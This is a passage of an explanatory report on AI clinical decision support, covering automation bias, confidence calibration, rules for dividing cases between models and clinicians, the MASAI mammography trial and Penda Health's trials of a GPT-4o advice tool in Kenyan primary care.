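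If the model has adapted its answer to the doctor's, their agreement is weak evidence that she is right. Software could avoid this by giving the model only the facts of the case and hiding its answer until she has entered hers. Neither answer would then influence the other, and a disagreement would be a useful reason to look at the case again.

Physicians who answered first spent about a minute longer on each case, though this difference could be due to chance. Among those who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. At that rate, a doctor who answered first for 20 patients a day would spend about half an hour more.

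### Training and forced reflection

Training takes more time at the start but doesn't slow every decision. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all completed a 20-hour course, yet those given flawed advice still scored 14 points lower than those given sound advice. Giving the same course to 300 doctors at a hospital would take 6,000 hours of their time, and the hospital would have little idea how much it helped, because the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

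Forced reflection requires people to think about a model's advice before they accept it. The clearest figures come from *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, in which students who could use ChatGPT freely accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, while students who also had to reflect accepted 39.7%. Both groups often followed its correct recommendations, so reflection did more than make students distrust ChatGPT.

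Doctors may benefit less from reflection. In Chanda's study, physicians had to answer alone and judge each citation before they could change their answers, yet they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. Doctors can catch a mistake by reflecting only if they know, or can find out, something that contradicts the advice.

*Faculty-supervised AI-supported BOPPPS-CBL and performance on a simulated neurological-emergency assessment*, a study of medical interns, suggests requiring an independent answer before showing a model's feedback, but adds that researchers still need to test directly whether this reduces uncritical reliance. Interns who used the AI-supported course complained more often that preparation took too long, but the study did not record preparation time.

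### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What it requires | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Reasons that the clinician can check and that look worse when the answer is wrong | Persuasive reasons for wrong answers |
| Withholding predictions | A way to identify likely errors in advance | Missed treatment when clinicians misread silence |
| Confidence signals | Lower ratings for wrong answers than for right ones | Rejection of right advice after a false warning |
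| Answering first | A model that has not seen the clinician's answer | Perhaps a minute or more per case |
| Training | Clinicians who apply what they learned when busy | 20 hours per physician in the trial |
| Forced reflection | Information that could expose the mistake | Extra time for each decision |

The model's confidence must track its accuracy if a design withholds uncertain predictions, shows confidence signals, or saves time by making doctors reflect only on doubtful answers. Having doctors answer before they see the model's prediction doesn't depend on this, but a doctor who disagrees with the model would still benefit from knowing how likely it is to be right.

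A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help a clinician tell which answers are wrong. If a model is right in 85 of 100 cases and gives 85% confidence every time, its confidence is the same for the 15 wrong answers as for the right ones. A more useful model might give 95% confidence in 80 cases and be right in 76 of them, and give 45% confidence in the other 20 and be right in 9. It is also right in 85 cases, but a clinician who checked only the 20 low-confidence answers would review 11 of the 15 errors.

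Specialized scores can meet the requirement reasonably well for patients like those researchers tested them on, as PIHCA did over most of its range. Language models are less dependable. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's survival probabilities were often poorly calibrated. Everett and colleagues found that the older GPT-4 could give different diagnoses for the same case, and list well-calibrated confidence among the advances that future tools could use. Letting models abstain from uncertain decisions may help, since Bokov and colleagues cite 2026 research in which this made them more reliable on medical text.

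Before a hospital adds a traffic light or withholds any answers, it can check whether its own tool's low-confidence answers are wrong more often. It could take several hundred past cases with known outcomes, group the tool's answers by confidence, and count the errors in each group. If the low-confidence answers are wrong hardly more often than the rest, a warning based on that confidence will mostly waste doctors' time.

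## Can cases be divided between the model and the clinician?

With explanations, confidence signals and forced reflection, the clinician still decides every case with the model's answer in view. This arrangement often fails to use all the information that the clinician and the model provide. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising where people alone outperformed the AI, and in tasks such as creating content. People who are better than the model at a task are probably also better at noticing when it is wrong.

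Those experiments are now fairly old, and *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such research gives people too little chance to learn how to work with the AI. Newer medical evidence is more favorable, but only when the comparison is with clinicians working without a model. Bokov and colleagues cite 2026 reviews in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis, though the effects varied a lot and unfavorable studies may have gone unpublished. They also cite a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' treatment plans, but the physicians took longer with it and did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone. The physicians who used CORA were less accurate than CORA alone.

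If clinicians can't reliably tell which of the model's answers to accept, a hospital could decide in advance which cases go to the model and which go to the clinician.

### The rule for dividing cases

In machine learning, "learning to defer" means training software to decide, for each case, whether to answer or pass the case to a person. In this setting that person is the clinician, and the hospital defers to the software whenever the software answers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem. Learning to defer differs from hiding doubtful predictions from a clinician who still decides, because the clinician never handles the cases that the software answers.

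Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the rule. Let x stand for the facts the software has about a case. Let L_M(x) be the average harm from the model's errors on cases with those facts, L_C(x) the average harm from the clinician's errors, and c(x) the cost of the clinician's time, in the same units. The case should go to the clinician when

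L_C(x) + c(x) < L_M(x).

If every error is equally bad, this becomes a comparison of accuracy. With p_M(x) and p_C(x) as the chances that the model and the clinician are right, the clinician should get the case when

p_C(x) − c(x) > p_M(x).

Suppose that 80% of a clinic's cases are routine and 20% are unusual, and that the two parties are right this often:

| | Model | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 95% | 88% |
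| Unusual cases | 60% | 80% |
| All cases | 88% | 86.4% |

If the model takes every routine case and the clinician every unusual one, together they are right in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% of cases. That is four percentage points better than the model alone, and the clinician handles a fifth of the cases. Whether the clinician's time is worth it depends on c. If an unusual case takes five minutes, the clinician spends 500 minutes on 100 of them and prevents 20 errors, or 25 minutes per error.

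Real software will send some cases the wrong way. Each routine case that goes to the clinician loses 7 points of accuracy, and each unusual case that the model keeps loses 20. If a share m of each kind goes the wrong way, overall accuracy is

92 − m × (0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 20) = 92 − 9.6m.

If the software misroutes a tenth of each kind of case, accuracy is still 91%. The advantage over the model alone disappears when m, the misrouted share, reaches 4/9.6, or about 42%. At 50%, the software assigns cases at random and accuracy is 87.2%, which is worse than giving every case to the model.

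Even perfect routing is well short of the ideal. If the model and the clinician made errors independently, at least one of them would be right in about 98% of these cases, so a clinician who always knew which answer to accept would beat the 92%. Experiments suggest that few clinicians come close to this. Routing is easier because the software only has to recognize the kind of case.

### What the software has to learn from

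To learn the rule, the software needs past cases that include the facts the model would have had, the clinician's decision, and the right answer. Many hospitals have the first two, but the right answer is harder to get. If the record holds only the clinician's own diagnosis, the software will score the clinician as nearly always right.

The clinician may also know things that the software doesn't, such as how the patient looked. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this. The software can't use that knowledge, but it can learn from past cases which kinds of cases clinicians tend to handle well.

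Mozannar and Sontag show that it can be a mistake to train a model on all patients and only then divide the cases by comparing estimates of how reliable the model and the clinician are on each kind. In their example, patients fall into two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. A simple model trained on everybody has to fit both groups and does badly on each. If the model were trained together with the software that assigns cases, it could be fitted to the smaller group alone, because the expert would handle the larger one.

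Hospitals usually buy a finished model that they can't retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system designed for such models. It uses only the model's confidence score, which for a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) might run from 0 for clearly normal to 1 for clearly cancer. CoDoC uses past cases to find the range of scores in which clinicians did better than the model. It might accept the model's answer below 0.1 and above 0.8, for example, and send everything in between to a radiologist. When the past cases include few cancers, many different ranges fit them equally well, so CoDoC smooths the data before choosing one.

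Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with a third opinion where necessary. They had caught 67.6% of the cancers that came to light within 39 months and correctly cleared 96.1% of the other women. If CoDoC had been used to divide the cases between the model and the radiologists, these figures would have been 68.3% and 96.9%, and the number of radiologist readings per woman would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7.

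A second setting caught 71.0% of cancers but cleared only 95.1% of the women without cancer. The researchers count that as no worse than the radiologists because they allowed a drop of up to five percentage points. But each one-point drop means ten more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, which could well matter to a screening program.

These are simulations on old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) refers to "hypothetical medical settings". The radiologists had read the mammograms in the usual mix, where nearly all are normal. If they knew that a model had already removed the easy ones, they might read the rest differently, and their accuracy could rise or fall.

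Dividing cases helps only if the clinician is better at some of them and the software can identify those cases. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial models but not the two best. Even when the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases, it barely improved on those two. Both models were much more accurate than the radiologists, and in no range of scores were the radiologists enough better to justify deferring to them.

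Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, object that CoDoC uses only the model's confidence to divide cases, when some decisions are too serious to leave to a model however confident it is. They propose that some cases go to the model alone, some to the clinician alone, and some to both together. Their main example is bowel biopsies, of which 30% to 40% are normal. A model could report the clearly normal ones alone, while a pathologist would check any suspected cancer. They think this suits radiology and pathology better than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change from hour to hour.

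The objection is valid against CoDoC, which sets one trade-off between missed disease and false alarms for all patients. It is weaker against Mozannar and Sontag's rule, since L_M and L_C can be larger where a mistake would do more harm. But someone has to decide how much larger, and they can't work that out from the past cases.

### The MASAI trial

The largest randomized test of software that allocates radiologists' work is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial program that scores each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10.

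In the study reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the program's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. For scores of 8 and above, the program also provided marks showing suspicious spots, which radiologists turned on after a first look without them. It flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists were told to call the women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

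The program made no other decisions. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists alone decided whom to call back. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they called back only 38.9% of the women in the flagged group. MASAI therefore tested whether a model can determine how much human attention a case gets, which is a more cautious division of labor than CoDoC's.

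The last row of the table counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. Its figures come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With the program | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
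| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so. They did not show that the program reduces interval cancers, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

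Screening with the program found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were found in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been discovered in that time. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught very early, and others may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones, with no increase in the lowest-grade early growths, which is reassuring. The next screening round should make this clearer, because if the program merely found some cancers earlier, fewer should be found in that group then.

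One radiologist with the program did better than two without it, and seeing the program's scores may have helped. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores on purpose, hoping that they would look harder at a 10 and clear a 2 more readily. They were trying to make good use of the same influence that causes automation bias. This seems to have worked, at least for these radiologists, most of whom were experienced. The researchers warn that people could rely on the program too much once they regard it as safe.

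A bolder step, which the trial did not test, would be to let the program clear women with low scores by itself. Among the first 39,996 women screened with the program, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found cancer in six of them. At 50 mammograms an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer. If the program had cleared these women, radiologists would have been spared about two-thirds of their remaining readings but would have missed at least six of the 244 cancers they found.

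*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes some evidence on letting a model read alone. The ScreenTrustCAD study compared different ways of reading the same mammograms. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many.

MASAI used one reading center, one brand of scanner and one program, so other programs may do worse. PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, also found a higher detection rate with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the rates as 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. But PRAIM was not randomized, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gap.

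### Combining two estimates

Routing discards one party's opinion in each case. When both have already given an estimate, combining them may be better. Suppose a doctor's and a model's estimates of a patient's risk are each typically off by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the typical error to about 7 points (10 divided by the square root of 2). If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging only reduces it to about 9.5 points.

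Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues (2026), in *Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence*, fitted a formula that combined physicians' judgments with a model's risk estimates for emergency patients aged 65 and over. Physicians said whether they would be surprised if the patient died in the next six months (the "surprise question"). The model, called GEST, estimated the risk of death over the same period from laboratory results, vital signs and medical history. In a formula of this kind, the physician's answer raises or lowers the odds of death implied by the model's score, by an amount learned from past patients.

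The model was somewhat better than the physicians. With its cut-off set to identify 83.8% of the patients who died, the same share as the surprise question identified, it correctly classified 61.5% of the survivors, compared with the question's 50.8%. Adding the physicians' answers barely improved the model's ranking of patients by risk, raising the AUC from 0.79 to 0.80. But the answers seemed to improve calibration, with the average gap between predicted and observed risk falling from about 4 percentage points to 1. Some of that improvement may have come from fitting the new formula to this hospital's patients. Refitting GEST in the same way without the physicians' answers would show how much.

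Better calibration helps patients whose risk is close to their threshold, but it required asking a physician about every patient, and physicians answered for only 37.6% of those eligible. Haimovich and colleagues therefore modeled a mixture of routing and combining. The model alone would classify patients at clearly low or high risk, and physicians would answer the question only for those in between, who could be as few as 5% of patients. Physicians in a busy department are more likely to give good answers if they are asked about one patient in twenty rather than all of them.

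### Losing the skill

The accuracy figures for routing hold only if clinicians stay as good as they were. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland that gives some reason to doubt this. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before they began routinely using an AI tool that points out adenomas, doctors found them in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. After routine use began, they found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without it, a fall of about a fifth.

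The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A single study also can't show whether the loss would last or practice would reverse it. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the finding as a signal that needs testing. Researchers could test it by introducing the tool at some clinics, chosen at random, and measuring unaided detection at all of them.

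Even if the tool caused the whole drop, using it could still be worthwhile. The same review describes two randomized trials in which similar tools raised detection by 14.4 and 8.8 points. If detection rises 14.4 points with the tool and falls 6 points without it, overall detection improves as long as doctors use the tool in more than 29% of examinations. With a gain of 8.8 points, the threshold is 41%. So the loss matters most where the tool is often unavailable, or where doctors train with it and then move to a hospital that doesn't have one.

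Routing could erode skill faster than a tool that assists with every case. In MASAI, radiologists still read at least one mammogram for every woman. In the clinic example, the clinician would stop seeing routine cases, and clinicians recognize unusual cases partly by knowing what routine ones look like. If the clinician's accuracy on unusual cases fell from 80% to 70%, the accuracy of the whole arrangement would fall from 92% to 90%. If it fell to 60%, the arrangement would be no more accurate than the model alone. And if the software failed for a week, a clinician whose accuracy had fallen to 70% on unusual cases and from 88% to 80% on routine ones would be right in 78% of all cases, down from 86.4%.

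A hospital could guard against this by sending a random tenth of routine cases to clinicians without showing them the model's answer. In the example, that would lower overall accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points, to 91.4%. Clinicians would stay in practice, and the hospital would keep collecting the data that the routing depends on. Otherwise its records would soon contain clinicians' decisions only on the cases the software had passed to them, and nobody could check whether the model was still more accurate than clinicians on the rest.

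## Do patients fare better when clinicians have decision support?

A clinic can diagnose more patients correctly without making them any healthier. Advice from a decision-support tool improves a patient's health only if the clinician sees it, believes it and acts on it. The advice must also be something she would not have thought of herself, and the treatment has to work.

Decision support that is usually correct may still help few patients. Suppose a tool gives correct advice in 900 of 1,000 visits, each with a different patient. In 800 of these, the clinician would have done the same without it. In the other 100, she sees the advice 80 times, believes it 60 times and acts on it 40 times. Most of those 40 patients would have recovered anyway or have an illness that treatment hardly changes, so perhaps four of them, or 0.4% of all the patients, do better because of the advice.

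Researchers have studied most of these steps at Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. The tool sends the notes from a visit, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the clinician the model's advice.

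### Advice that changed nothing

In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied 258,106 visits and found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians seemed to like the advice, since 99.5% of their ratings were positive, though they rated only 31% of responses. But they mostly used the tool for difficult or unclear cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. A clinician who is confident but wrong about a familiar-looking case may therefore not ask for advice. For this reason, Obong'o and colleagues suggest designs that offer advice without being asked.

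Even when clinicians asked for advice, they often left their plans unchanged. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from the summer of 2024 in which a clinician had requested the tool's most detailed advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits but led to no changes in 62%. The reviewers found a safety concern in the clinician's first notes in 547 visits. In 118 of these (22%), the clinician removed or reduced the risk after seeing the advice. The tool gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians followed at least part of it in 67 of them (58%).

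Clinicians seem to have followed bad advice more than twice as readily as good advice. However, a later audit of the 37 cases with the most serious concerns found that most involved omissions by the tool, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can follow that kind of advice without changing her plan, but she has to change it to follow good advice about a mistake. The gap may therefore reflect reluctance to change a plan as much as misplaced trust in the tool.

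### Fewer errors in 39,849 visits

Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 to run automatically whenever a clinician finished an important part of the record. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell meant advice the clinician could choose to open, and a red alert meant a serious concern the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

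In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

These gains took time. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software also silently checked visits in the group without the tool, so Korom and colleagues could compare the share of visits that ended with a serious concern unresolved. At first this share was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and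 stayed at 40% among the others.

The physicians who rated the notes could judge only what clinicians had written down. The tool flagged gaps in the notes, so some clinicians may have recorded more without treating anyone differently. This could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, and perhaps some of the other improvements. OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked there.

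Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and fewer than 40% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not. The difference was not statistically significant.

### The trial that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of patients' health at the same clinics, conducted between April and July 2025 with funding from the Gates Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the redesigned tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14.

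The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know which group each patient was in, decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, at 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

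The two figures can point in opposite directions if the groups' patients came from different clinics. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but their patients were very unevenly divided. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The trial had assigned clinicians and not patients, and there were only about six clinicians per clinic, so such imbalances could easily arise. This invented example shows what they can do:

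| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic. It looks harmful in the totals only because most of the patients treated with it attended clinic B, where failure is more common. The trial adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, so the adjusted figure is the better guide to the tool's effect.

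That figure corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. The estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence of a benefit than it seems, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

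The same panel of physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. Clinical officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnoses, the completeness of their notes and their treatment plans. This agrees with Korom and colleagues' findings, and this time OpenAI did not choose the raters.

Care may not have improved as much as the notes did. Clinical officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be only in what they wrote. The researchers found no clear difference in the specific decisions they measured, such as whether patients received the correct antibiotic or started treatment for high blood pressure. But some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real improvement.

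After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which may be because the antibiotics were cheaper. The language model cost about 4 cents per consultation, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system. Patient satisfaction and the median visit length, 11 minutes, were the same in both groups. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

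### What clinicians did after 1,000 red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. They judged its advice safe and appropriate in about 92% of them (definitely in 494 cases and mostly in 424). They rated it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases and neutral in 40.

Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their decision about whether to follow it was justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716 (71.6%). The advice was neutral or unsafe in at most 82 of those 716 cases. In at least 634 cases, then, the panel considered the advice safe or mostly safe but thought the clinical officer's decision was unjustified.

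Clinicians had to acknowledge each alert before continuing, yet they usually took only part of its advice, so blindly following the tool was evidently not the main problem. Some may have had good reasons that are missing from the records, such as a patient who could not pay for a test, but such reasons seem unlikely to account for most of the 716 cases. If they don't, a more accurate model would help these patients less than finding out why clinicians set good advice aside.

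### Why a modest benefit is hard to detect

Many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says that even a meaningful improvement in clinicians' reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. Detecting a small change in an uncommon outcome requires a very large trial.

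Let p₁ be the failure rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The difference is squared, so a trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect half the effect. Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than a patient chosen independently. The trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying the total by 1.5, and they expected to lose touch with 10% of patients. With the same allowances, the formula gives these totals for both groups together:

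| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 7,700 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 244,000 |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | 182,000 |

The trial's planners calculated that they would need 9,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting the benefit that the trial estimated, which is about half as large, would have taken roughly 36,000. Detecting a reduction of a tenth in the rate, which might still be worthwhile for a tool this cheap, would take well over 100,000. The last row of the table is close to the rate of death or hospital admission in the trial. Agweyu and colleagues also report simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

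A trial could need fewer patients if it studied visits where the tool has more to correct. In the study by Korom and colleagues, diagnostic errors fell by 32% in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, twice the reduction in all visits. The software could check every visit silently, and the trial could include only patients whose notes triggered such an alert. It would have to use the first check of each visit, before any advice had influenced the notes. Even then, clinicians who had used the tool for weeks might trigger fewer alerts because they had learned from earlier ones, which would make the two groups of patients less alike.

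### Other tools in primary care

Older tools also changed what clinicians did more than how patients fared. A 2020 *BMJ* meta-analysis by Kwan and colleagues pooled 108 controlled trials, mostly of reminders and alerts. The tools raised the share of patients receiving recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results, such as reaching a target blood pressure, the share of patients who achieved them rose by a median of only 0.3 percentage points.

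Two systematic reviews from October 2026 examined whether tools that use machine learning or other AI do better. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies in routine care. It included only work published by the end of 2025, which excluded the Kenyan trial. Two of the ten studies were trials that measured outcomes patients would notice, and neither showed a benefit. In one, 12% of children with asthma had a flare-up when their doctors received a model's reports, compared with 15% of the other children. That trial had only 184 children, too few to distinguish a useful effect from chance.

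The other trial tested a tool that showed Norwegian physiotherapists how similar patients had been treated. Fewer patients had a clinically important improvement in everyday function with the tool (59.7%) than without it (70.3%). The gap was smaller than the trial's threshold for an important difference, and patients' overall rating of their improvement was about the same in both groups. The physiotherapists used the tool little, and mainly to reinforce what they already did, so the worse result is hard to attribute to it.

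*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. It found steadier benefits where a decision followed fixed rules and led to an obvious next step, as in screening and referral. Results were less consistent for problems such as chronic pain, where treatment has to be tailored to the patient and depends on what the patient wants. But the review compared different tools in different places, with only three or four studies of each kind, and it rated all four randomized trials at high risk of bias. None of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the tool or overrode it, so we can't tell whether the disappointing tools gave poor advice or clinicians ignored good advice.

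Randomized trials outside primary care have had clearer results for breast screening and for prompts to discuss patients' goals, though the prompts changed doctors' behavior more than patients' outcomes.

### Sepsis alerts and prompt responses

One of the most encouraging results comes from a non-randomized study by Adams and colleagues (2022) of a machine-learning alert for sepsis at five American hospitals. The study examined 6,877 patients with sepsis who had not yet received antibiotics when the alert came. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

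Patients whose clinicians responded promptly may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival. A doctor can confirm sepsis quickly in a patient with a high fever and an obvious infection. It takes longer in a frail patient with vague symptoms and several other diseases, who may be more likely to die however fast the doctor responds. Clinicians may also respond faster on well-staffed wards, where patients get better care in other respects. Adjustment removes only the differences that the records capture. But doctors may also respond faster to the patients who look sickest, which would make the study understate the benefit of a prompt response.

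All of these patients had an alert, so comparing faster with slower responses doesn't show how patients would have fared without the tool. To measure how many lives the alerts save, researchers would have to switch them on at randomly chosen hospitals or wards and count deaths among all patients there, including those the tool missed.

### Conditions linked to benefit

Researchers often say that decision support works best when it comes at the right time, fits the clinician's workflow, gives her something she can act on, and addresses care that needs improving. Most of the evidence for these conditions comes from experience with single tools or from comparisons between studies, and very little comes from randomized comparisons.

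The evidence that timing matters comes from Penda's own testing. The developers first considered running the model only when a patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The developers instead ran the check when the clinician finished each part of the record, and later cut the average wait for a response to under three seconds. This is a plausible explanation for why late advice fails, but Penda did not randomly assign clinicians to early or late advice.

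Fitting the tool into clinicians' workflow has similar support. Even after eight months with the first version, clinicians requested advice in fewer than half of visits. The redesigned tool checked their work automatically. Coaching also seemed to help, but Penda began it soon after making the software faster, so the study can't separate their effects. An experiment could isolate the effect of coaching by giving every clinician the same software and coaching a random half.

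Randomized evidence comes closest to supporting the idea that clinicians need something they can do in response to decision support. Jain and colleagues describe an American trial that randomly assigned clinics to one of three ways of detecting dementia. With usual care, 12.4% of patients received a new dementia diagnosis. With an algorithm that flagged patients from their records, 10.3% did, a difference that could be due to chance. With both the algorithm and a patient questionnaire, 15.4% did (adjusted odds ratio compared with usual care 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.64). The questionnaire may have helped because it gave clinicians a way to follow up on a flag. But no clinics used the questionnaire alone, so it might have worked just as well without the algorithm.

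Another randomized trial in the same review tested a model that screens routine electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Clinicians who received its results could order an ultrasound of the heart to check, and new diagnoses rose from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. The trial did not test how much of this increase came from clinicians having a clear next step. In a third trial, prompts about drugs that prevent HIV had no clear effect overall but worked better for clinicians who already cared for people with HIV. Those clinicians probably knew how to start the drugs, though they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

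Kwan and colleagues found that tools had larger effects in trials where fewer patients were already receiving the recommended care. The trials also differed in their tools and patients, but this pattern could still help explain the modest result in Kenya. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, and Korom and colleagues report that earlier automatic reminders, together with other quality programs, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

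Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might therefore do more good in clinics with lower standards. But Penda's clinicians also have laboratories, imaging and a fairly reliable supply of drugs. A clinical officer without these may make more mistakes that the tool could catch, but may also be unable to order the test or give the drug it recommends.

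## What should a clinician do when the model disagrees, and who answers for it?

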